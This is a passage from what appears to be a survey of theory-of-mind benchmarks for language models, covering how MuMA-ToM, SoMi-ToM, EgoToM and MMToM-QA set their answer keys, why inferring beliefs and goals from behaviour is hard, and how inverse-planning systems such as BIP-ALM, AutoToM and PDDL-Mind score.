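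*Mind the Perspective* (2026) tests the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3 Flash, but only on forward-belief questions. *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses only backward questions, because small models score close to the maximum on the others. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored at most 64.5% on false-belief questions, and its reasoning could still confuse what was true with what the character believed. It remains unclear how well the strongest current models do on the backward questions alone.

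### Honest mistake or sabotage

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) puts two people in the simulated apartments that MMToM-QA uses. One may be trying to help the other, hinder them, or do something else. The paper calls these aims social goals.

Helping and hindering depend on beliefs in a way that looking for wine does not. Jessica has to tell Kevin where she thinks a magazine is to help him find it, or send him somewhere she thinks it isn't to hinder him. If she is wrong about where it is, an attempt to help him will fail, and an attempt to hinder him may lead him to it.

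In one item, Kevin asks where the magazine might be. Jessica answers that she found one inside the bedroom cabinet. The video shows Kevin going to the cabinet, where there is no magazine. Suppose, leaving indifference aside, that Jessica is equally likely to be helping or hindering, and equally likely to believe that the magazine is or isn't in the cabinet. With invented probabilities for her answer, the observer gets:

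| Jessica wants to | She thinks the magazine is in the cabinet | At the start | Probability that she names the cabinet | After she names it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| help | yes | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| help | no | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| hinder | yes | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| hinder | no | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

After her answer, the probability that she is helping is still 50%, and so is the probability that she believes the magazine is in the cabinet. The observer has learned only which goal probably goes with which belief. If she believed what she said, there is a 90% probability that she was helping and made an honest mistake, and if she knew the magazine wasn't in the cabinet, it is equally probable that she was sabotaging Kevin's search.

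An observer with no further information must rely on how much people usually know. If Jessica has an 80% chance of knowing that the magazine isn't there, the probability of sabotage is 74%.

MuMA-ToM avoids this problem by instructing the model, in the question, to assume that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet. This assumption eliminates the two "yes" rows and makes hindering the right answer.

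### Three types of question

MuMA-ToM has 225 episodes and 900 three-option questions, divided equally into three types. In 150 episodes the two people talk. In the other 75 they say nothing, and the text describes one part of the events while the video shows the rest, so the model needs both. The average video lasts about 36 seconds, and the average text is 136 tokens long, compared with about 1,600 in MMToM-QA.

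| Type | What happens | What the question asks | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Mary tells John that there is beer on the coffee table, and he finds it there | If she was trying to hinder him, where is she least likely to have believed the beer was? | on the coffee table |
| Social goal | Jessica sends Kevin to a cabinet with no magazine in it | If she knows what is in the cabinet, was she helping, hindering or indifferent? | hindering |
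| Belief about another's goal | David puts a book on a desk, and Sarah moves it to the coffee table | Which combination of Sarah's belief about David's goal and her own social goal is most likely? | she thought he wanted it on the coffee table, and was helping |

Mary's case is the reverse of Jessica's, because her directions are true but she meant them to mislead. In both cases, the question supplies one variable and asks for the other. Shi and colleagues designed the questions this way because several combinations of mental states would otherwise explain the events equally well. Each item therefore has one clearly best answer, but the model never has to weigh the combinations. A model can even get Mary's item right by choosing the place she mentioned.

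Each option in the third type combines a belief with a goal, which looks more like joint inference, but the two wrong options contradict themselves. In one, Sarah thinks the book is already where David wants it and moves it to help him. In the other, she thinks he wants it on the coffee table and moves it there to hinder him. The options leave out a fourth combination that is coherent, in which she thinks he wants the book on the desk and takes it away to hinder him. The item therefore tests whether a model can recognize a coherent pair of belief and goal, but not whether it can choose between two coherent pairs. One of the wrong options also mentions that Sarah moved the book to the coffee table, so a careful reader might not need the video.

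### How people and the first models did

Eighteen people answered a sample of 90 questions, with three people answering each question. The models are those that Shi and colleagues originally tested. Guessing would score about 33%.

| Accuracy (%) | All questions | Belief | Social goal | Belief about another's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.5 | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 |
| LIMP | 76.6 | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 |
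| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.4 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 52.8 | 93.6 | 37.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 |

Shi and colleagues found that models often failed to recognize when one agent was hindering another. In one episode, Jessica knowingly sends Michael to a fridge with no beer in it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro concluded that she was helping because she had answered his question. Models also missed small or partly hidden objects in the videos. But that can't be GPT-4o's main problem, because it still scored only 53.2% when the researchers gave it the correct list of actions.

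LIMP is the researchers' own system and uses inverse planning. Its hypotheses have three parts: what the person believes about the apartment, what her social goal is, and what she thinks the other person wants. For each hypothesis H, it computes

P(H | actions, words) ∝ P(H) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | past, H) × π(uₜ | past, H)

where aₜ is what she does at step t, uₜ is what she says, and "past" covers the initial scene and everything both people have done and said so far. Speech enters the formula in the same way as movement. GPT-4o supplies the probabilities by judging whether each action or remark is likely under the hypothesis. Without this inverse planning, LIMP's score fell from 76.6% to 55.3%, so GPT-4o was much better at judging what a saboteur would say than at recognizing one. BIP-ALM, the system that Jin and colleagues built for MMToM-QA, scored 33.9% because it has no way to represent one person's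 goals towards another. Later systems do better than LIMP, including AutoToM at 81.4%.

### SoMi-ToM: three agents in Minecraft

*SoMi-ToM* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the video game Minecraft, where AI models control three characters who must make something together, such as a boat. All three cooperate in 20 of the 35 tasks, while in the other 15 one of them, Jane, secretly tries to delay the others. The benchmark has 1,225 questions with three options each.

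Most of the questions (1,050) are asked from one character's viewpoint. The model gets that character's screenshots, the conversation, the game's messages to that character and the crafting goal, and has to say what materials or tools a character currently has. Fan and colleagues describe this as inferring beliefs about physical states. But the correct answers come from the game's own inventory, so a model can answer by keeping count of the items, without working out whether anyone is mistaken about what a character has.

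The counting is difficult, though, and sometimes requires distinguishing intentions from results. A character may say she will collect three logs and then find only two. Models often counted three, despite a warning in the prompt that starting to collect something doesn't guarantee getting it. People scored 90.0% on these questions, while the best model, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, scored 59.5%.

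The remaining 175 questions use a video that shows the whole task from an outside view. Thirty-five ask what the group was trying to make, and 140 ask who did what. People got all the sampled goal questions right, and two of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL, scored 100% on goal questions in at least one setting. The goal questions have one hidden variable, the crafting goal, and the finished object often reveals it.

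Jane's intention would be the most interesting thing to ask about, since her chatter could be clumsy help or deliberate obstruction, just as Jessica's directions could be a mistake or a lie. But none of the questions are about whether Jane is obstructing the others. Instead, the model answers other questions on the condition that she is.

### EgoToM: real footage from a head-mounted camera

The behavior in the benchmarks above comes from programs or stories. *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Ego4D, a collection of real first-person videos with written descriptions of each action. It has 351 questions about the camera wearer's goals, 334 about their beliefs and 354 about what they will do next.

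Nobody recorded what the wearers were thinking, so GPT-4 Turbo inferred it from what they did after the clip ended. Li and colleagues gave it a sample answer in which a person picks up scissors, trims a thread and passes it through a needle, and the inferred belief is that the thread was too thick for the needle's eye. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote wrong answers using only descriptions of what happened before the clip ended. Li and colleagues removed questions that language models could answer without any information about the clip, and checked the rest by hand.

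The footage doesn't directly show the wearer's goal or belief, and separate questions test each. The wrong beliefs are all compatible with the true goal, so working out the goal doesn't help to choose the right belief. Four options about thread and needles would themselves reveal that the wearer is sewing. The right choice depends on the state of the task. For example, someone who has already checked a lawn mower's oil tank shouldn't still think that the oil might be low.

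People scored close to 90% on goals, 70% on beliefs and 77% on actions. Most models scored above 80% on goals but just over 50% on beliefs and actions, where guessing would score 25%. The human scores come from only four people at Meta, who answered 225 of the questions.

People predicted actions better than beliefs, which is odd if they predict actions by first inferring beliefs. Li and colleagues offer two explanations. The last frames sometimes show the next action beginning, and people may not always think about mental states when they predict behavior. In either case, correctly predicting an action is weak evidence that the observer inferred the belief behind it.

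### Newer benchmarks and what they hide

*SpatialToM* (2026) shows the model a 3D environment from the viewpoint of one agent watching another. Its 1,172 questions are about what the other agent can see, knows and will do. Items can include the agents' goals, so a question about knowledge need not involve inferring a goal.

*AffToM* (2026) uses real videos of groups to test reasoning about how people's emotions depend on their changing beliefs about each other. It therefore combines beliefs with emotions rather than with goals. *MindPower* (2025) covers both beliefs and goals, and also requires the model to choose a robot's actions. According to *MindHelper* (2026), one of *MindPower*'s two tasks is to correct a person's false belief and the other is to infer an unstated goal, so each task centers on a single hidden variable.

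| Benchmark | Behavior | What is hidden | Is tracking one variable enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM, backward questions | written stories | what the character saw and believes | yes, belief; the desire is stated |
| MuMA-ToM | simulated, two people | belief, social goal, belief about the other's goal | usually; the third type requires matching a belief to a goal |
| SoMi-ToM | AI players in Minecraft | inventories or the crafting goal | yes |
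| EgoToM | real, first person | goal, belief and next action | mostly; each question asks about one |
| *SpatialToM* | 3D scenes, first person | what the other agent sees and knows | often, when the goal is given |
| *MindPower* | videos for a robot to respond to | a false belief or an unstated goal | largely; each task centers on one |

None of these benchmarks asks for both the desire and the belief behind one piece of behavior, as the food-truck experiment did.

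### Known minds or natural behavior

Benchmark designers usually have to choose between knowing what a person was thinking and showing unscripted behavior. A simulator like the one behind MMToM-QA gives the designer the person's goal and beliefs but produces a narrow range of behavior. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* identifies household settings and synthetic videos as the main limitation of multimodal benchmarks such as MuMA-ToM, and calls for real footage. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* and add that such benchmarks don't test models while they interact with anyone.

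A benchmark can record agents' mental states without giving an observer enough evidence to infer them. The program behind MuMA-ToM records whether Jessica was lying, but her directions and the cabinet without a magazine fit either a lie or an honest mistake. Shi and colleagues had to add an assumption to make the question answerable, which removed most of the joint inference. A designer could instead extend the episode until the evidence rules out one explanation, for example by showing Jessica looking into the cabinet before Kevin asks.

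Real footage captures the variety of everyday behavior, but the benchmark's designer has to infer the mental states, just as the tested model does. EgoToM's answers depend on GPT-4 Turbo finding a belief that makes sense of the camera wearer's later actions, which is itself a form of inverse planning. People disagree with these answers 30% of the time, and it is hard to tell whether the people or the answers are wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a wearer can reasonably have several beliefs at once, and suggest also comparing models with the spread of people's answers.

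There are compromises between the two. Jin and colleagues assigned goals to real people and let them search a simulated apartment, so they knew the goals without scripting the searches. Fan and colleagues mention a benchmark by van Groenestijn that combines people's behavior with their inner monologues as they rearrange objects in a simulator. A designer could also assign goals in a real kitchen by telling someone with a head-mounted camera what to find and recording which cupboards she opens. The designer would then know her goal and much of what she knows. Her guesses about the unopened cupboards would still be hidden, and asking her about them might change where she looks next.

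## Fixing the right answer

A benchmark's answer key can come from three sources: the program that controls an agent, which records the goal and beliefs it gave the agent; a vote among people who look at the item; or a calculation of the posterior of an ideal observer, who draws the best conclusion the evidence allows. When these sources disagree, a model can reason well and still be marked wrong.

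AGENT relies on the simulator's record of each agent's preference, which its program assigns at random. *ToMATO* (2025) does something similar for conversations. Language models play the characters and write out a thought for each remark. That thought is the right answer, and three of the same character's other thoughts are the wrong ones.

Benchmarks more often use human judgments to check the answer key than to supply it. Shu and colleagues checked a quarter of AGENT's test trials by having ten people rate how surprising each one was. Individual participants agreed with the key only 91% of the time, but averaging cancelled out their errors, and the mean rating was higher for the implausible ending every time. BIPaCK's score of 96% is therefore higher than a typical participant's but lower than the group's.

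MMToM-QA bases its right answers on what an ideal observer would infer, so they can differ from the simulator's record. For example, one question supposes that Jennifer wants a cupcake. The record may show that she is looking for something else and thinks a cupcake is unlikely to be in the cabinet, but the right answer is still that she expects one there.

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) builds the ideal observer from the tested model's own predictions. The researchers ask the model what people with various beliefs and desires would do, apply Bayes' rule to its predictions, and compare the result with the mental states it infers from actions. A more lenient version accepts any inferred mental state that would lead the model to predict the action. Neither version needs an external answer key, but both test only consistency, so a model that makes strange predictions about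 how people act could pass.

### When the true goal is the less likely one

Jin and colleagues describe an item in which Karen opens an oven that contains a plate and a cupcake, then closes it. The question is whether she wants a plate or a salmon. Suppose that the simulator told her to find a salmon, that the two goals start out equally likely, and that people have some idea where things are, so a person who wants a plate is more likely to try this oven. With invented probabilities:

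| What Karen does | Probability if she wants a plate | Probability if she wants a salmon | Chance that she wants a salmon, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the oven | 0.6 | 0.3 | 33% |
| Closes it without taking anything | 0.05 | 0.95 | 90% |

If the clip stops when Karen opens the door, the simulator's answer is "salmon" and the ideal observer's is "plate". The question is which is more likely, so "plate" is the better answer, even though it is false. If the answer key came from the simulator's record, a perfect reasoner would get this item wrong, along with about a third of all items with the same odds. A model that did much better than that would have to use something other than the evidence about Karen. If the clip runs until she closes the door, the two sources agree.

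The simulator's record can also depend on facts that the reader never gets. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023), which introduced SymbolicToM, describes this problem in ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories modeled on the Sally-Anne test. Some of the stories don't specify which room a container is in. In one, a reader with common sense would assume that a pantry is in the kitchen and answer "pantry", but the answer key lists "basket". The researchers added a sentence stating where each container is and corrected some wrong answers to questions about what one character thinks another believes.

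Common sense can also lead people to a different answer from an ideal observer's. If the probability that Jennifer expects a cupcake in the living-room cabinet starts at 50%, her walk there raises it to 90%. But if people rarely expect cupcakes there, and the probability starts at 10%, the same walk raises it only to 50%. Starting from 5%, it reaches 32%, and the right answer changes. Nearly everyone tested agreed with the key on such items. Still, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) uses results from a team that replaced the names of objects and places in MMToM-QA's text with letters, because some of them violated common sense. This removes the conflict, but it also removes knowledge that people normally use to interpret behavior.

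### Asking people again

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, recruited 117 people to judge 30 items from each of nine benchmark tasks. Two of the tasks, BigToM and the ambiguous stories in *ToMBench* (2024), test theory of mind. The nine did not include BIB, AGENT or MMToM-QA. For the BigToM and ToMBench items, participants rated every answer option from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted the highest-rated option as the participant's choice.

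| Task | Responses | Agreement expected from guessing | Agreement with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 285 | 50% | 82% |
| *ToMBench*, ambiguous stories | 120 | 25% | 53% |
| Average of all nine tasks | 2,685 in total | varies | 69.7% |

*ToMBench* reports 100% agreement for the same ambiguous stories. Its creators wrote the items themselves after psychology experts trained them, and people with shared training may agree on answers that outsiders would dispute. The 53% is imprecise because it is based on about four responses per story, but the gap between it and 100% is too large to be due to chance.

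An agreement rate of 82% doesn't mean that 18% of BigToM's answers are wrong. Perhaps about four in five people agree with the key on every item, in which case the majority supports all of it. Or perhaps everyone agrees on most items and nearly everyone rejects the key on the rest. Only results for each item can distinguish these cases. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows how much this matters with human ratings of software. For summaries of code, serious disagreement was confined to between 3% and 12% of the items. For the notes that programmers attach to their changes, it affected nearly half. (BigToM does contain some mistakes: the team that put letters into MMToM-QA also found errors in BigToM and used a corrected version.)

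### Degrees of belief

A forced choice discards information about how strongly the evidence supports an answer. When Karen opens the oven, one model might give a 65% probability that she wants a plate, and another 99%. Both choose "plate" and get full credit, but only the first is close to the ideal observer's 67%. After Karen closed the oven, BIP-ALM rated her actions as 1.32 times as likely if she wanted a salmon as if she had the other goal. If both goals were equally likely at the start, that implies only a 57% probability that she wanted a salmon, but BIP-ALM got the same credit as it would have for being certain.

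Votes have the same limitation. If everyone is 70% sure of an answer, the vote is unanimous. If 70% of people are certain of that answer and 30% are certain of the other, the vote is split, although the average degree of belief is the same. Ying and colleagues therefore asked for a confidence rating along with each judgment. Many judgments fell in the middle of the scale, even though the answer keys allow only the extremes, and people were often confident in these judgments. On some items, though, people clustered at opposite ends of the scale, and both groups were confident.

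Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, found that average ratings on a sliding scale can be very stable, which matters if they are to serve as an answer key. They took pairs of possible consequences from an older forced-choice test and split them, so that people judged each consequence separately, such as how likely it is that the crops perished, given that there was a drought. Each of the 210 items got 25 to 30 ratings. When new groups rated 30 of the items, their average ratings correlated with the original ones at 0.98, or 0.97 with slightly different instructions.

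The researchers also asked eight reasoning models to rate every item 30 times. The models agreed with people about what was very likely or very unlikely but rarely gave ratings in the middle of the scale. On a sample of 30 items, increasing the models' reasoning effort never changed their median rating significantly. Most of these items concern everyday events rather than mental states, so the result may not carry over to beliefs and goals. If it does, models could do well on two-option questions while badly overstating how much a person's behavior reveals.

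Kamath and colleagues also found that the models' ratings varied much less than people's. This matters more if the aim is to reproduce the range of opinion in a population than if it is to test inference, because an ideal observer would give the same rating every time.

### What the keys take for granted

All of these answer keys depend on assumptions about the agent. In Jin and colleagues' model, a person has one goal, remembers what she has seen, and chooses the actions that best serve that goal given her beliefs. In Shu and colleagues' BIPaCK, an agent's goal is always an object. BIB's irrational agents are a partial exception, but they are irrational only in that they move inefficiently.

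Mary, who closed a cabinet containing chips, wants a condiment bottle according to the key. Without the assumptions, her behavior has other explanations.

| Assumption | What Mary may be doing if it is false |
|---|---|
| She acts sensibly | She wants the chips but doesn't notice them |
| She has one goal object | She wants both, and will come back for the chips |
| She has no habits | She looks through all the cabinets whenever she enters the kitchen |
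| She doesn't forget | She came for the chips, but it has slipped her mind |

Some departures from these assumptions do little harm to a two-option key. Suppose that 20% of people would close the cabinet out of habit, whatever they wanted. The probability that Mary wants the bottle would then fall from 95% to 80%, or to 65% if half of all people had this habit. A habit unrelated to the goal weakens the evidence but can't reverse it. The two-option answer would reverse only if people were more likely to leave an object behind when they want it than when they don't. A graded key is more fragile, because a drop from 95% to 65% changes the right answer.

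That sounds absurd, but behavior alone can't rule it out.

### Separating goals from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn about someone's goals without knowing how rational they are. Their argument goes as follows:

1. What people do depends on what they want and on how they turn wants into actions. A reward function, R, describes what they want. A planner, p, covers the rest, including every bias and limitation. Together they produce the person's policy, π, which is what the person would do in each situation: p(R) = π.
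2. The observer sees only behavior. To make the task as easy as possible, suppose that the observer knows π completely, so there is nothing left to learn by watching.
3. Every pair of planner and reward function that produces π fits the evidence perfectly.
4. Every possible reward function belongs to at least one such pair, because there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces π anyway.
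5. Behavior alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

Suppose that James always takes wine when he can have either wine or an apple.

| What James wants | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| wine | He picks what he wants most | takes the wine |
| an apple | He picks what he wants least | takes the wine |
| neither | He takes wine out of habit | takes the wine |

If James refuses to cross the house for wine, he may want wine but dislike the walk more. Or he may dislike wine, enjoy the walk more than he dislikes wine, and choose the option that is worse for him. More observations don't help distinguish these explanations, because reversing both his wants and his way of choosing always leaves his behavior unchanged.

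Choosing the simplest explanation would not reliably pick out the first one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes very little extra code, so the perverse James is about as simple as the sensible one. The James who acts out of habit is at least as simple as almost any other, since the program only has to describe what he does. A realistic account of a person also has to specify which mistakes they make and how large these are, so it is probably more complex. This last claim is a conjecture, and comparisons of simplicity depend partly on the programming language, but neither point affects the five steps above.

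Inverse planning avoids the problem by assuming a planner. The likelihood of behavior given a goal is a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

An observer can't calculate this without P(p), the probability of each way of choosing, and can't learn that probability by watching James. Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs among the human limitations that a planner has to account for. MMToM-QA therefore lets an observer explain odd behavior by a false belief but not by other limitations, such as forgetting.

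Their poker example suggests another way to fix the right answer. Alice has a hand that only one pair of cards could beat, but her opponent Bob is playing very confidently. She matches his bet. She may want his money and believe the odds that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe his confidence is justified. Her call makes sense either way, but the procedure by which she decides would differ. She would estimate her chances from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behavior in the second. Designers can inspect a simulated agent's procedure because they wrote the program and know which variable stands for the goal, but nobody can yet do the same for a person searching a real kitchen.

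### Testing shared assumptions

People constantly infer each other's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation alone. A benchmark designer can reply that the benchmark is meant to test for these assumptions. Shu and colleagues similarly argue for building human expectations into AGENT, because a machine that works with people has to predict how they will interpret behavior, even if another interpretation fits equally well. On this view, a model fails if it infers that Mary is perverse, because people wouldn't infer that.

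This is a good defense of the benchmarks, but it requires a large concession, that the right answer is what people would conclude about Mary, which may not be what she wants. If observers all underestimate how often people act out of habit, they will agree on the wrong goal, and a model that makes the same mistake will get full marks. A system meant to learn what people want needs evidence that its assumptions about them are true, and a high score on these benchmarks doesn't provide it.

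The assumptions may also be less widely shared than the defense requires. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behavior. Asking people about themselves doesn't fully solve the problem either, because even the order of the questions can change how they describe their own values.

### Validating a key

The following steps would catch most of the problems described above:

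1. **Compare the record with the evidence.** Calculate the ideal observer's posterior using only what the model will see or read. If it favors a different answer from the simulator's record, extend the clip, supply the missing fact or drop the item.
2. **Ask enough outsiders.** Jin and colleagues had five people answer each question they tested. If only 40% of people in general accept an answer, it will still win a majority of five about 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 15% of the time.
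3. **Collect ratings and confidence, and publish them for each item.** An average over the whole benchmark can hide a small group of items with wrong answers.
4. **Find out why people disagree.** Ying and colleagues distinguish evidence that is truly ambiguous from a question that people interpret in different ways. A confusing question needs rewriting. An ambiguous item is worth keeping, with the spread of human ratings as its key.
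5. **Change the assumptions about the agent.** Recalculate the answers for people who sometimes forget, act out of habit or want two things at once. If the favored option changes, the item depends on an assumption that the designer should either state in the question or test separately.

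## Running models and reading the scores

A score on MMToM-QA or MuMA-ToM depends on how researchers ran the model as well as on the model. GPT-4o scored 44.0% on MMToM-QA when researchers asked it the questions directly, and 95.0% inside a system from October 2026. For the system, researchers changed the model's input, what they asked it, and how they turned its replies into an answer.

### Asking the question directly

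In direct prompting, a tester gives the model the story, the question and the options, and records its answer. The direct prompt in *UserHarness* tells the model to use only the story and to end with a line naming one option. A program then looks for that line and marks the answer.

When a benchmark includes video, a tester can show the model some frames, as Jin and colleagues did with GPT-4V, or leave the video out. *AutoToM* and several later projects instead convert the video to text, merge it with the written description, and call the result fused input. This lets researchers compare how well systems reason without differences in vision affecting the scores, but the language model no longer has to pick out events from the video, such as a character walking past the fridge.

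### Filtering the story first

SimToM, which Wilf and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses two prompts. The first has the model list the events the character knows about, and the second asks the benchmark question with only those events as the story. In the Sally-Anne task, the first step leaves out the event where Anne moves the marble, so that event can't mislead the model when it answers.

In *AutoToM*'s tests on MMToM-QA, SimToM raised GPT-4o's score on belief questions from 55.7% to 75.7%, but its score on goal questions fell from 32.3% to 26.3%. A false-belief question becomes easier when SimToM filters out the fact that the person doesn't know. In many goal questions, though, the important fact is something the person did see, such as the chips that Mary left in the cabinet, so the filter doesn't remove it.

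SimToM does even worse when the observer has to work out what the character knows. In one of BigToM's backward questions, a monkey nibbles a florist's fresh roses, and she then starts arranging them in a bouquet. Her action is the only evidence of whether she noticed the damage, but SimToM has to decide what she knows before it considers the question. On backward questions, it scored 25% when the character knew about the change and 75% when the character didn't, compared with 63.5% and 62% for GPT-4o alone. The two SimToM scores add up to 100%, as they would if it gave the same answer to both versions of every story.

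### BIP-ALM on one item

Jin and colleagues built BIP-ALM (Bayesian inverse planning accelerated by language models) along with MMToM-QA. BIP-ALM uses a language model to estimate how likely each action would be if the person had a certain goal and belief. It then computes the answer from these likelihoods using Bayes' rule, rather than taking it directly from the language model.

In one item, Mark walks to the kitchen, opens and closes the stove and four cabinets, and is about to open the microwave. (The benchmark reuses names, and this is a different Mark from the one in the cupcake example.) If he has been trying to get a salmon, does he think there is one in the microwave?

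1. **Parsing the text.** GPT-4 translates the description into short symbolic statements, such as In(salmon, microwave), and a list of actions.
2. **Parsing the video.** A vision module works out where Mark and the objects are in each frame and writes this in the same notation.
3. **Fusion.** The system matches the actions in the text to the frames of the video and merges the statements into one description for each step.
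4. **Parsing the question.** GPT-4 turns each option into a pair of a goal and a belief. Here both pairs have the goal of getting a salmon. One has the belief that it is in the microwave, and the other has the belief that it isn't.
5. **Comparing the pairs.** The system computes how much more probable one pair is than the other.

With the report's earlier symbols, the comparison in the last step is:

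P(g₁, b₁ | s, a) / P(g₂, b₂ | s, a) = [π(aₜ | g₁, b₁) / π(aₜ | g₂, b₂)] × [P(b₁ | b̂ₜ₋₁, sₜ) / P(b₂ | b̂ₜ₋₁, sₜ)] × ∏ᵢ [π(aᵢ | g₁, b̂ᵢ) / π(aᵢ | g₂, b̂ᵢ)]

The first factor compares how well the two pairs explain the latest action. The second compares how plausible the two beliefs are, given what the person believed a moment before. The third covers every earlier action i, where b̂ᵢ is the system's estimate of what the person believed at the time.

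For Mark, the third factor is 1 because both pairs have the same goal. If the second is also 1, because he hasn't looked in the microwave yet, the ratio depends only on the first. With the same 0.9 and 0.1 as in Jennifer's case, the ratio is 9, and the system's answer is that Mark expects to find salmon in the microwave.

Goal questions use more of the formula. In Mary's item, the two pairs have different goals, so every action she has taken contributes a ratio. The informative action is closing the cabinet that contains the chips, which favors the condiment bottle by 19 to 1 with the probabilities used earlier. Her other actions should contribute ratios close to 1, but small errors multiply, and the videos average 36 actions. If the language model rated each of 28 uninformative actions as 10% less likely for someone who wants the bottle, the errors would multiply to 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05,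 and cancel the evidence from closing the cabinet.

The quality of these estimates therefore matters a lot. Jin and colleagues got them from small language models fine-tuned on the training videos to predict a person's next action, and the best version scored 76.7%. Liao and colleagues list only 56.2% for BIP-ALM with GPT-4o, a much larger model. The small models probably did better because they had learned how people in the simulator behave. BIP-ALM did equally well on the videos in which real people controlled the character, so the small models had not merely memorized the planner's habits.

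### AutoToM's search for variables

Designers have to tell BIP-ALM in advance which mental variables to consider. AutoToM has a language model choose them for each question, starting with as few as possible and adding more only if the answer is still uncertain. It rates each candidate model by

U = −H − 0.02n

where n is the number of hidden variables, and H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty. With two options, H is 0 if the system is certain and 0.693 if both options are equally likely. AutoToM accepts an answer once U reaches −0.693.

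In Kavya's case, the first model includes the state of the roses, what she observed and what she believes. It is unclear from the story whether she saw the damage, so the probability that she thinks the roses are fresh is 50%. With two hidden variables, U is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733. This is too low, so AutoToM adds her goal and her action. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use roses she knows are damaged, so the probability rises to 97% and U rises to −0.195.

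AutoToM searches through the time steps in a similar way, starting with the latest action and going back one step at a time while U remains too low. It divides Mark's search for salmon into 23 steps but needs only the last, because opening the microwave makes it 99.8% probable that he expects salmon there.

The threshold is easy to reach, since with three hidden variables AutoToM accepts any answer it assigns a probability above about 67%. This works for Mark because his last action is the relevant one. On a goal question, the decisive event may be several steps earlier, and a slightly misleading last step could end the search before AutoToM reaches it.

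An early version scored 75.5% on MMToM-QA. A variant that always used the full set of variables scored higher, at 79.8%, and a variant that considered only the last step scored almost as high as the early version, at 74.3%. But on MuMA-ToM, where one person's goal can be about another person, always using the same variables lowered the score to 50.8%, from 81.4% for the full system. The search helps mostly by letting one system handle different kinds of question. It also takes a lot of computation, as the early version called the language model about 31 times for each MMToM-QA question.

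### Tracking events and adjusting the evidence

LIMP, the inverse-planning system for MuMA-ToM, describes mental states in ordinary language instead of symbols. ThoughtTracing (2025) has a language model write several guesses about a person's mental state, then revises the guesses and their weights as the person acts. *MindZero* (2026) instead trains a model to infer mental states. Liao and colleagues use a planner to estimate how likely a person's actions are under the mental states the model proposes, and they reward the model for proposals that explain the actions well. The training needs no examples labeled with mental states, and the trained model answers in a single pass.

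PDDL-Mind, the method in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, uses an ordinary program instead of the language model to record what each person has seen and heard. The language model translates the starting scene, then the events, into the Planning Domain Definition Language, a notation that gives the conditions each action requires and the effects it has. The researchers wrote rules for seven actions, including opening, grabbing and telling. The program carries out the events, ignores any whose conditions don't hold, and updates the record. The language model then answers the question from this record, so the method calls it three times in total.

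With GPT-4o, this method scored 88.3% on MMToM-QA, and 77.4% when the program didn't carry out the events. *Algorithmic Primitives* concludes that low scores on such benchmarks mainly reflect mistakes in reading the story and keeping track of it, rather than mistakes about beliefs. That is partly convincing, but the program does more than keep track of the story, because its record lists what the person has seen, which is close to the evidence that a goal question depends on. The researchers also inspected 40 of the remaining errors on MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM. In 27 of them, the record was correct and GPT-4o still drew the wrong conclusion.

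PIP-ToM, the system that Liao and colleagues published in October 2026, keeps a separate record for each person of what they did, saw and heard. It then adjusts the likelihoods from an inverse-planning model:

L′ = min(1, L × Φ)

L is the original likelihood, and Φ is above 1 if the evidence supports the option, below 1 if it contradicts it, and exactly 1 if the evidence is irrelevant to the question or the person had no access to it. For evidence from behavior, Φ ranges from about 0.34 to 1.75. Suppose the original model gives Mary's behavior a likelihood of 0.5 whether she wants chips or the bottle. The strongest adjustments would change this to 0.17 for chips and 0.875 for the bottle, raising the probability that she wants the bottle from 50% to 84%.

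These adjustments follow rules that Liao and colleagues wrote for each kind of question. Without them, PIP-ToM's goal score with GPT-4o falls from 90.3% to 70.5%, about the same as AutoToM's, while its belief score falls only from 99.7% to 96.7%. Most of PIP-ToM's gain over AutoToM on goals therefore comes from the researchers' rules about evidence, not from better judgment by GPT-4o.

### Scores on MMToM-QA

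| Method | Language model | Input | Year | Belief (%) | Goal (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | video and text | 2024 | 97.5 | 88.5 | 93.0 |
| Direct prompting | GPT-4o | fused | 2025 | 55.7 | 32.3 | 44.0 |
| SimToM | GPT-4o | fused | 2025 | 75.7 | 26.3 | 51.0 |
| ThoughtTracing | GPT-4o | text | 2025 | 78.4 | 37.8 | 58.1 |
| AutoToM | GPT-4o | fused | 2025 | 96.7 | 69.3 | 83.0 |
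| Step-by-step prompting | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | text | 2026 | 93.3 | 51.5 | 72.4 |
| PDDL-Mind | GPT-4o | text | 2026 | 91.0 | 85.7 | 88.3 |
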